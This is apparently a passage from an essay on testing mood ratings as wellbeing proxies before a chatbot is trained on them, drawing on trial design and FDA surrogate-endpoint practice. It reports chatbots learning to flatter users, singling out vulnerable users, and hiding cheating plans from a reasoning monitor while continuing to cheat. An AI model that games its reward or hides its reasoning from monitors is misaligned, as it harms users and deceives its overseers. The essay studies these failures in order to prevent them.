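blended score = λ × trained + (1 − λ) × original

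Users get the original model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 imitate weaker training, and values above 1 imitate stronger training. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a particular message with praise 10 percent of the time and the trained model does so 40 percent of the time. The blend would do so 21 percent of the time at λ = 0.5 and 80 percent at λ = 2.

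In the experiments, blended models behaved much like models retrained at the matching strength, although the text began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Blending requires running two models, which doubles the time and memory needed for each reply. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, training a single model to imitate the blend.

Blending has a more serious limitation for this trial. If an exploit emerged late in the strong run, every blend will contain some of it, even though a real run at half the strength might never have developed it. A blend at λ = 2 also can't show an exploit that would emerge only with further training. Liu and colleagues suggest using blends to find promising strengths and then retraining only at those. The company could do the same, using blends in the pilot and models trained at the chosen strengths in the main trial.

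Steering is another easy way to create trial arms. Kirk and colleagues used it to produce all five of their versions from one model. In their tests, when a user asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point warmth scale, while models given their style by a written prompt shifted by about four points. Users in a trial with prompted versions could therefore accidentally undo their own assignment by asking for a different style.

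But a steering vector varies a trait that researchers have already thought of, so it can't replace training on the proxy. It is more useful afterwards. If wellbeing falls in the strongly trained arms and those models turn out to flatter people, the company can steer a single model to five levels of flattery to test whether flattery was the cause.

### Randomizing users and measuring outside the chat

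The company should assign each person to one version for the whole month, rather than assigning each conversation separately. A WHO-5 score measures a person's wellbeing, so the company could learn little about any one version from the score of someone who had talked to three.

The company should also average each user's ratings before analyzing them, so that each person counts once. If half the variation in mood ratings is between people, 14 ratings from one person give only about as much information about a group's average as two ratings from different people. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each of a million prompts were independent, although many came from the same users.

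The company can collect mood ratings in the app, as it would in normal use, but the WHO-5 must be given outside it. In the app, a chatbot could praise users just before the questions appear or remind them how much they have achieved together, and people who had stopped using the app would never see the questions. An outside research group can avoid both problems by sending the questionnaire by email or text message. No one who trains the models should have access to the outcome data, because the questionnaire becomes another training target if its results influence training.

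The trial records the mood the reward model predicted, the mood users reported, and users' wellbeing, so the company can tell whether the reward model or the mood rating itself has failed.

### How many people the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two arms is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) / δ²

where δ is the smallest effect the trial should detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The correlation between people's scores at the start and at the end is ρ. Adjusting for starting scores removes differences that existed before the trial, so a high ρ saves a lot of people.

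| Smallest effect | No adjustment | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,240 | 29,430 | 20,020 |

A correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of participants needed, but it is optimistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, collected 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials that used questionnaires. The average was 0.50, and correlations tended to be lower at later follow-ups. Longer questionnaires may have higher correlations. Kirk and colleagues' margin of error for emotional health, a score based on 23 questions, was about half what it would have been without adjustment, which suggests a correlation above 0.8. The company can measure ρ in its pilot and should plan for 0.5 until then.

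A trial with a control and four trained versions needs 23,550 people, or 4,710 per arm. Testing against the no-harm mark requires the same number, because ruling out a loss of 0.05 SD when there is no true effect takes as large a sample as detecting a gain of that size.

### Finding where wellbeing stops rising

The invented results below come from a trial of that size. Mood runs from 0 to 100.

| Training on mood | Effect on mood | Predicted effect on WHO-5 | Measured effect on WHO-5 | 95% confidence interval |
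|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +2 | +0.04 SD | +0.04 SD | 0.005 to 0.075 |
| Moderate | +4 | +0.08 SD | +0.06 SD | 0.025 to 0.095 |
| Strong | +7 | +0.14 SD | +0.02 SD | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Very strong | +10 | +0.20 SD | −0.08 SD | −0.115 to −0.045 |

Mood keeps rising as training gets stronger, but wellbeing peaks around moderate training. Weak and moderate training pass the benefit threshold. Strong training also passes the no-harm threshold, although the old relationship between mood and wellbeing overestimates its benefit sevenfold.

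The trial can't locate the peak exactly, because weak and moderate training differ by 0.02 SD and confirming that difference would take 29,430 people per arm. The company should therefore approve the strongest version that passed, rather than a training strength estimated from a curve drawn between the arms.

Testing four versions creates four chances of a false success. One remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, which would require about 42 percent more people. Another is to test the versions in order, from weakest to strongest, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the overall risk of a false success at 5 percent without extra people, and it suits a company that wants to know how far it can optimize against the proxy. However, the weakest version may fail only because it barely changes anything, which would end the sequence too soon, so it has to be strong enough to have a detectable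 effect.

### Harm to a small group

An average can hide harm to a few people, such as the 2 percent of simulated users whom chatbots learned to single out. If 2 percent of users lose one standard deviation (SD) of wellbeing, or 20 points on the WHO-5, the mean falls by only 0.02 SD. Detecting that drop takes about 39,200 people per arm without adjusting for starting scores.

Counting people who get much worse is not a better method. With ρ at 0.5, about 16 percent of people would drop 20 points or more over the month even without the harm, because of ordinary fluctuation and measurement error. The harm would raise that to 16.5 percent, and detecting the increase would take about 45,700 people per arm.

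The company therefore has to recruit vulnerable people on purpose. Suppose low WHO-5 scores, loneliness and few social contacts at the start identify a tenth of users, and this group includes everyone the chatbot would harm. One in five people in the group would then be harmed, the group's mean would fall by 0.2 SD, and about 400 people per arm would be enough. Finding 800 such people means screening about 8,000 users. To estimate the effect on all users, the company has to weight this group down to its real share.

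This works only if the screening questions identify the right people. A model might respond differently to some people because of something the questions don't cover, such as a recent bereavement or a particular way of writing. One way to find such gaps is to read the conversations of the people whose scores fell furthest, with their permission.

### Follow-up, dropout and whom to recruit

A month is long enough for the WHO-5, but effects can change later. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs about a breakup were still less distressed than the control group after a month, but the difference was smaller than after a week. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, the Flourish app's effect on positive feelings grew from 0.23 SD in week 4 to 0.33 SD in week 6. A single measurement can't show whether an effect will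 shrink or grow, so the trial takes a second one on day 90.

After day 28, everyone could move to the control version, and measurements at day 90 would show which effects last after people stop using the trained chatbot. Leaving people on their assigned version would reveal slower harms, such as friendships that fade over several months, but it would also expose some people to the most strongly trained version for three times as long. A reasonable compromise is to continue only the versions that did no detectable harm by day 28.

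Trials with longer follow-up lose more people. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks and kept 91 percent of those who started, with no difference in dropout between arms. *Living with AI Companions* reached 37 percent of its original sample after about a year. To end with 4,710 people per arm, the company would have to start with about 5,180 per arm at 91 percent retention, or 12,700 at 37 percent.

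About a quarter of the people *Living with AI Companions* reached had stopped using chatbots. A trial's analysis must count people who quit in the arm the company assigned them to. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* correctly included everyone, however little they used the app.

Paid participants are reliable, and a company can recruit them to match the population. But they chat because someone pays them to, usually for a few minutes at a set time. If the main harm of mood training is that people talk to the chatbot late into the night, a trial with ten-minute sessions will miss it. Real users behave naturally but are more likely to ignore a questionnaire.

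It is probably best to recruit real users who volunteer, and to pay them for answering questions but not for chatting. This is also cheaper. At £12 an hour, paying 25,900 people for five hours of sessions each would cost about £1.6 million, while paying them for half an hour of questionnaires each would cost about £155,000. The volunteers will still differ from users who decline, so the company should compare the two groups' age, usage and mood ratings.

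### Safety, stopping rules and consent

The trial should start with simulated users because they can't be hurt. Some should seem lonely, impulsive or easily led, and staff should read the conversations that the reward model scored highest. A version of the model that encourages drug use or lies to users shouldn't be tested on people. But simulated users can't show what happens to a person's wellbeing, so passing this stage only justifies starting tests on people.

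A small human study comes next. Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate their steered models before the main trial, and dropped the most extreme settings because they made the model less coherent. The company could then open the trial's arms in stages, starting with the weaker versions and adding a stronger one only when the previous one has shown no harm. Staging protects participants but adds weeks to the trial, and each new arm needs control users who start at the same time, because mood and wellbeing change with the season.

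An independent board should monitor the results, as in a drug trial, and have the power to close an arm. It needs rules written in advance, because five looks at the data, each with the usual 5 percent threshold, give about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. The board could demand strong evidence before declaring an early success but act on weaker evidence of harm, since hurting people by keeping a harmful arm open is worse than losing some information by closing a harmless one.

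The board will be slow to notice harm to individuals, so participants also need a way to stop. Kirk and colleagues gave people in their study a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, who found that it was pressed only for technical problems. If the chatbot has affected a user's judgement, they may not press the button, so a short weekly check outside the chat would also be useful, with trained staff to contact anyone who reports a crisis.

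Vulnerable people are the ones the chatbot is most likely to hurt. The argument for including them in the trial is that releasing the model without one would expose far more of them to it, without monitoring. That justifies a closely monitored trial of a version the company seriously intends to release, but not having lonely people use a very strongly trained model just to complete a graph. Vulnerable people should join an arm only after it has done no harm to other users, and people in an acute crisis shouldn't take part.

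Agreeing to an app's terms of service isn't enough consent for this trial. Researchers should tell volunteers that the company may have trained their chatbot to raise their mood ratings, that this could make it flatter them, and that the trial is meant to find out how this training affects their lives. Every arm gets the same explanation, so the comparison remains fair. But knowing this might make people more wary of praise, so the effects may be smaller than among users who don't know.

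### A checklist from medicine

Medical researchers have agreed on nine items to disclose in the plan of a trial whose main outcome is a surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) set them out in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, after surveying researchers, patients, regulators and others from 30 countries. The main outcome of the trial proposed here is the WHO-5, not a surrogate, but checking its plan against the items still exposes gaps. The items apply in full to any later trial that measures only mood.

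| What the plan should state | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Which measure is the surrogate, and for what | The mood rating, for the WHO-5 on day 28 |
| Why use it | It arrives within minutes instead of a month |
| Which other surrogates the team considered | Thumbs-up, satisfaction, regret, an AI judge |
| Evidence that it is valid, and in this setting | Trials of prompt edits, but none of models trained on mood |
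| Whether the sample size is based on the surrogate threshold effect | No, on detecting 0.05 SD on the WHO-5 |
| Plans to confirm the result on the target outcome | The WHO-5 again on day 90 |
| Whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms | Not harms to groups it didn't recruit, or after day 90 |
| Whether participants know about the surrogate | Yes, before they agree to take part |
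| Who can use the data | Outside researchers, without names or conversations |

Even in medicine, researchers neglect the item on consent. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published protocol that told participants about the surrogate, so they adapted one as an example. Trials often lack plans to confirm their results, too. Manyara and colleagues cite a survey of cardiovascular trials in which only 27 percent of those with a surrogate as the main outcome led to a later trial of the target outcome.

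They also recommend recording the target outcome even in trials too small to measure it precisely. In the BELLINI trial, the cancer drug venetoclax delayed the worsening of multiple myeloma, but more patients died. The researchers noticed this because they had recorded deaths.

A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, has 11 items for the finished report, most of which match the list above. It adds that the abstract should name the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, and that researchers should interpret their result in light of how well validated the surrogate is. If the main outcome combines several measures, they should report the effect on each one. If a company averages mood, satisfaction and return visits into one score, these separate results would show whether the whole gain came from return visits.

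Both guidelines cover what a company discloses about a trial, not how it designs one. A company could complete every row honestly and still run a poor trial, but readers could tell from the disclosures that the trial was poor.

### Is such a trial too slow?

Training, checks, recruitment and a month of use would take about ten weeks, and the day-90 results would arrive about two months later. At Meta's pace of one release every five weeks, the company would have replaced its chatbot twice before the first results and almost four times before the last. A product manager could reasonably object that the results will always come from a model nobody uses any more.

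The trial evaluates a training recipe and strength that the company can use in several releases, not a single model, so the objection isn't decisive. During the trial, the company can keep shipping bug fixes, new features and better models, with mood training at the last strength that passed, or no mood training if none has. Only stronger training on mood has to wait, and the trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that users lose little from the delay.

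The work can also take less time than people expect. Kirk and colleagues ran their calibration study and both month-long trials, with more than 3,800 participants in total, between 4 April and 25 June 2025. A large chatbot company already has the users, the software for random assignment and the servers. The 25,900 people in this trial would be about one in 19,000 of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

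The objection is still partly right, because a new base model may find exploits that the old one couldn't, and nobody has shown how long a result like this stays valid. When the base model changes substantially, the company should repeat the trial with only two arms, the control and the strongest approved training. This requires about 9,400 people to complete the trial. If base models change faster than even this shorter trial can finish, the company has no current evidence about mood training on the model it is selling. It can still release the model, but without the mood reward.

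## Deciding what a proxy may be used for and checking it afterwards

A mood rating that isn't safe as a reward may still be good enough to watch on a dashboard, so a company has to decide which uses its evidence supports. US drug regulators handle the same problem by grading surrogates and tying each grade to a use.

### How the FDA grades surrogates

The FDA calls a surrogate a "candidate" while researchers are still testing whether it predicts a benefit to patients. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has strong biological or epidemiological support but too little trial evidence to establish that it predicts a benefit. It can support accelerated approval, a provisional route for drugs against serious diseases. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. It can support traditional approval, the FDA's ordinary route.

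Acceptance is also narrow. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* ties each surrogate to a disease, a group of patients, a type of approval and a way in which the drug works. These are five of its entries, simplified:

| Disease | Surrogate | Approval | Drugs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Blood pressure | Traditional | Any mechanism |
| High cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Traditional | Lipid-lowering drugs |
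| HIV | No detectable virus in the blood | Traditional | Antivirals |
| Early Alzheimer's disease | Fewer amyloid plaques in the brain | Accelerated | Monoclonal antibodies |
| Breast cancer | Disappearance of the tumour before surgery | Accelerated | Any mechanism |

Some surrogates on the FDA's list can be used only under certain conditions. For example, a company can use bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after the drug has reduced spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The FDA updates the list every six months and removes a surrogate from accelerated use if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit.

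The list's main weakness is that it doesn't show how strong the evidence for each entry is. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the list has more than 200 entries and proposes adding a summary of the evidence to each. The memo cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA ran on cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival. The disappearance of breast tumours is on the list, although its trial-level R² was only 0.03 across 12 trials. A chatbot company that copies the format should add a column for the evidence.

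### Accelerated approval and the duty to confirm

A company that receives accelerated approval has to run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients. If the trials fail, or the company doesn't carry them out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Meanwhile, patients may be taking a drug that doesn't work, and less is known about its safety because the first trials tend to be small or short.

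According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies' confirmatory trials had no final protocol or no patients more than a year after accelerated approval. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approving a drug this way. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) interprets "underway" to mean that the trial has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is progressing well enough to meet it. For cancer drugs, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmation is about three years.

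The breast cancer drug bevacizumab (Avastin) shows the system working, though slowly. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008 based on one trial. In that trial, the drug delayed the worsening of the disease by a median of 5.5 months but didn't help patients live longer (FDA Law Blog, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Two confirmatory trials were already running, and the FDA received their results in November 2009. In those trials, the delay was only 1.2 to 2.9 months, depending on which chemotherapy patients took with the drug (*Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*).

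The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to recommend withdrawing the approval. The agency agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits, because the drug caused more serious side effects and did not prolong life (FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin*). The FDA's commissioner revoked the approval in November 2011, after a two-day hearing that June (The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*). The results had arrived 21 months after the approval, and the FDA took another two years to revoke it.

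A later trial of bevacizumab repeated the original drug combination. Patients on the drug did about as well as before, but the comparison group went 8.8 months before the disease worsened, instead of less than six. Much of the original effect was therefore probably luck, and a chatbot company that promotes a proxy after one striking result should expect the next result to be weaker. Both confirmatory trials also used the surrogate as their main outcome, with survival as additional information. A trial meant to confirm a wellbeing proxy should have wellbeing as its main outcome.

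Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows the consequences of applying the "reasonably likely" standard too loosely. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it clears amyloid plaques. The Institute for Progress points out that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The FDA's own statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the drug's main trials. The agency's outside advisers had recommended against approval, and three of them resigned after the approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only within approved trials, and the manufacturer later took it off the market.

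Amyloid remains on the FDA's list. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears it, slowed decline by about a quarter over 18 months in a trial of some 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it traditional approval in 2023. That result supports using amyloid as a surrogate for some drugs, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined how often these provisional judgements that a benefit is "reasonably likely" are later confirmed, using 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases (43 percent). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, in many cases because of another result on a surrogate. Some of the other drugs may also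 help patients, but a trial that measures only a surrogate can't show whether they do.

The duty to confirm also doesn't apply to many cancer drugs approved on the basis of a surrogate, because they never entered the provisional route. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that used a surrogate to extend a drug to new uses, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

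### A ladder of uses for wellbeing proxies

A chatbot company could grade its proxies in the same way, starting with how it wants to use them. The ladder below is a proposal, not an industry standard. Each step down puts more optimization pressure on the proxy, so it should require stronger evidence.

| Use | What the company does | Evidence it should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tracks the mood rating and looks into changes | The rating is reliable, users understand the question, and the company knows who doesn't answer |
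| Warning limit | Holds back a release if the rating falls too far | A trial links low ratings to low wellbeing, and the company has estimated how often the limit misses harm |
| Launch decision | Releases a change on the rating alone | Trial-level surrogacy for that class of change, with audits in place |
| Data filter | Uses the rating to choose training examples | A trial in which users of a model trained on the chosen examples do at least as well as users of one trained without the filter |
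| Reward | Trains the model to raise the rating | A trial of models trained at several strengths, with approval only up to the strongest that passed |

A warning limit needs less evidence than a launch decision because a mistaken warning only delays a change. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are harmful, and the limit stops 60 percent of those along with 10 percent of the harmless ones. It holds back 15 changes, six of them harmful. Of the 85 that pass, four are harmful, which lowers the harmful share from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but passing doesn't show that a change is safe.

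A proxy can be acceptable as a warning even if it is unacceptable as a goal. For example, a sudden rise in conversations at three in the morning is a good reason to investigate a new version of a model. But a fall in these conversations isn't evidence that users' lives improved, and a model rewarded for reducing them might do so by being unpleasant at night so that users leave.

If the case for the mood rating is strong but incomplete, the company could release a promising version provisionally while a trial measures users' wellbeing, much as accelerated approval works for drugs. The trial should have enrolled people before the release, and the company should state in advance which result would make it withdraw the version. Withdrawing a chatbot version is much easier than withdrawing a drug. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. But users can become attached to a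 chatbot, so withdrawing it gets harder the longer the company waits.

Data filters belong near the bottom of the ladder, even though they look like quality control. If the company keeps the highest-rated quarter of its conversations for training, a trick that earns high ratings can become four times as common in the training data. If each new model reproduces what it learned, five rounds of this can make the trick about a thousand times as common (4⁵ = 1,024). Filtering out conversations that fail a safety check is less risky, but the model can still learn harmful behaviour that the check misses, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

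Drug regulation has no equivalent of the last two uses, because a drug doesn't learn from the surrogate endpoint. Even a proxy that has been fully validated for launch decisions therefore needs a new trial before the company trains a model on it.

Whatever grade a proxy receives, the company should record its permitted use as narrowly as the FDA does. An entry might read: "Mood after a chat is a proxy for the WHO-5 on day 28 in adults who use the general chatbot. It may be used for release decisions about prompt edits that raise mood by at least 2.3 points, but not for new models or for training." A product team that wants to use the rating for something else would have to ask for a new entry and supply the evidence.

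### Limiting the damage when a proxy is the reward

Developers have several ways to make training on an imperfect proxy less dangerous, but none can replace a trial that measures wellbeing.

**Caps** stop the reward from rising beyond a set level. For example, the company could count every mood rating above 7 as a 7. In the earlier example, a chatbot picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts, and one draft in 100 contains a trick worth at least 20 points. Without a cap, a draft with a trick wins almost every time. With a cap of 2, about 8 percent of ordinary drafts also reach the maximum, and the chatbot picks among the tied drafts at random, so one with a trick wins about 11 percent of the time. If each trick reduces the user's benefit by 3 units, the cap raises the average benefit from -2.99 to 0.83.

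The cap also ignores real differences between good drafts, so even with no tricks, the average benefit would fall from 2.29 to 1.32. And it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat below the cap. If flattery is the easiest way to get a user from 5 to 7, training will still teach the model to flatter.

**Using several measures at once** makes it harder for the model to raise its reward with a single trick. If the company averages them, a large gain in mood can offset a loss of time with friends, so it is safer to reward mood only while the other measures stay above a minimum. Adding measures with similar errors helps little. If the errors of five equally noisy measures correlate at 0.6, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only 32 percent, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 40 percent. Mood, satisfaction and thumbs-up clicks probably have this problem, since flattery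 can raise all three. A test that counts how often the model endorses bad plans would add more. Anything that none of the measures covers would still be unprotected.

A measure also stops being an independent check once it is added to the reward. If a company adds its sycophancy test to the reward, for example, a good score on that test is no longer reassuring. The company should keep at least one good measure out of training altogether.

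**Limits on drift** penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence. They discourage wholesale changes but can miss targeted ones. Suppose training leaves the chatbot unchanged for 98 percent of users and gives the other 2 percent replies that were each 1,000 times less likely before. The average KL divergence is

0.02 × log 1,000 = 0.14

Picking the best of 16 drafts for everyone produces a drift of 1.84, more than ten times that of the targeted change. A limit loose enough to allow this ordinary improvement would therefore also allow the targeted change. The company could measure drift separately for lonely or impulsive users, if it can identify them. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the model learned the unwanted behaviour of saying goodbye despite the drift penalty.

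**Early stopping** ends training before the proxy and the outcome diverge. The proxy's own score can't show when to stop, because it can keep rising after the outcome has started to fall. A wellbeing questionnaire would show the decline, but it takes a month, and Han and colleagues' training runs took one to two days. The company can instead stop at an optimization strength that passed an earlier trial, though this fails if the new model goes wrong sooner than the old one did. It can also stop when results on a quick independent test get worse, which fails if the test misses the harm.

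### Why deciding by proxy removes the evidence of failure

While a company is validating its mood rating, it also measures wellbeing for every change, so it can see when the two diverge. Once it starts releasing changes based on the mood rating alone, it measures wellbeing only for the doubtful cases it still sends to a trial. If the rating then stops predicting wellbeing for changes that raise mood a lot, the company won't know, because it no longer tests those changes.

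Schultzberg proves that when only doubtful changes are tested, the results are compatible with any rate of harm among the untested releases, from none to all. No statistical method can determine that rate from the trial data alone.

Teams can also cause the failure by repeatedly adjusting a change until its score just passes the release threshold. More releases then end up close to the threshold, where the risk is highest. Engineers may also learn which adjustments raise the score without helping anyone.

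Schultzberg simulated this kind of failure. In each period, 150 proposed changes arrived, and the company released about 19 of them based on the proxy alone. The release rule was designed to keep useless or harmful changes to at most 10 percent of these releases, and at first the figure was under 6 percent. From the seventh period on, once a change had raised the proxy by 2 points, further gains predicted a worse outcome. The share of useless or harmful releases rose to 31 percent, or about six per period. Monitoring the changes that still went to an A/B test detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

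### Audits, holdouts and expiry dates

A company can recover the missing evidence with an *audit experiment*, in which it randomly picks some of the changes it would have released on the proxy alone and measures the outcome for them in a randomized trial. The choice has to be random because a team that picks its own audits may choose the changes it feels surest about. The audit needn't delay the release, since most users get the new version immediately while a small group keeps the old one for comparison.

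When Schultzberg's simulated company audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the failure in 96 percent of simulations, typically three and a half periods after it began. Useless or harmful releases after the failure fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. When the company kept using the proxy and updated its rule with the audit results, it made 31 such releases, and they were a larger share (36 percent) of everything it released on the proxy. After the link changed, no rule based on the proxy could get the risk below 21 percent. After a failed audit, all changes of that class should therefore go back to full trials until the company understands what went wrong.

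Audits are more useful for companies that make frequent small changes, such as prompt edits. Detection took roughly 27 audits, and a company with ten releases a year would need almost three years to run that many, even if it audited every release. This comparison is rough because the amount of noise would differ in a wellbeing trial. A company that releases so rarely saves little by deciding on the proxy and might as well measure wellbeing each time.

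Auditing a few of the changes the proxy rejected is also worthwhile, because a company that never tests them can't find out whether it is rejecting good ones. For example, a rule based on extra heartbeats would have rejected beta blockers.

A *long-term holdout* is a test for harm that builds up over many releases. The company randomly keeps a small group of consenting users on an old version for, say, a year, while everyone else gets each update. Suppose ten releases each lower wellbeing by 0.01 SD. A trial would need about 118,000 people per group to detect one such loss, if starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.5. Together the losses come to 0.10 SD, which a holdout can detect with about 1,200 people per group.

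The holdout can't show which release caused the harm, and its users miss real improvements. The company should still give them security and safety fixes and let them leave the holdout. A fairer way to test the effect of training on mood ratings is to compare against a group that gets every new model, trained the same way but with no weight on the mood rating, so that its users still get the other improvements.

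Google has used similar long experiments for search advertising. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured how users learn to ignore or trust adverts, and built a model that predicts this slow effect from short-term measures. Because of the results, Google halved the number of adverts in mobile search. The study measured behaviour towards adverts, not wellbeing, but it shows that a large company can measure slow effects and act on them even when this reduces short-term revenue.

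Approval for a proxy should also expire. The clearest reason to end approval is a new base model, which may respond to the same reward in new ways. Rewording the mood question or replacing the AI judge changes the proxy itself, so the company should recheck it against people's answers or labels. Approval should also end on a fixed date, perhaps a year away, because who uses the chatbot and what for can change gradually. After approval expires, the company should use the proxy only for monitoring until someone produces new evidence for it.

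That default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using the measure. American drug regulation often does the opposite and leaves old surrogates in place, so the Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to re-examine every listed surrogate each year and retire those that fail. The Federation argues that companies, especially small ones, would gain from knowing which surrogates they can trust, in response to the likely objection that this would slow down new drugs.

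### What developers say they do

OpenAI has been fairly open about its aims, such as giving less weight to time spent and more to long-term satisfaction. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within set limits, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. For Dana, who wanted to pass an exam, this points towards practice questions rather than the choir.

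The Model Spec sets standards for behaviour, and testers can check whether a model's replies meet them. Even when replies meet the standards, finding out whether they leave people better off a month later requires following up with those people.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks the model to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, is useful evidence against using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, but it compares those ratings with signs in the transcript, not with how users' lives went afterwards.

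An OpenAI study also illustrates why a company should keep some measures out of training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to read another's written reasoning during training, and penalized the model being trained when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. That model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. The researchers therefore advise against strongly optimizing what models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if a company trained a chatbot to reduce the distress users report, users could end up mentioning their distress less often without feeling any better.

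As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published several randomized trials that validate a wellbeing proxy by comparing effects on a quick signal with effects on users' later wellbeing, though they may have unpublished results. The closest published work is the month-long ChatGPT trial that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. It measured both time spent and loneliness, but it was a single trial and wasn't designed to test whether effects on one predict effects on the other.

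Chatbot companies also have financial reasons not to check their proxies. Anderson and colleagues note that chatbot platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. They add that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less would be better for the user. In medicine, the Federation of American Scientists expects drug companies to have little interest in studies that could discredit the surrogates behind their own products, so it wants public agencies to fund them. A chatbot company whose revenue depends on return visits has the same conflict of interest when it decides whether to test return visits as a proxy for wellbeing.
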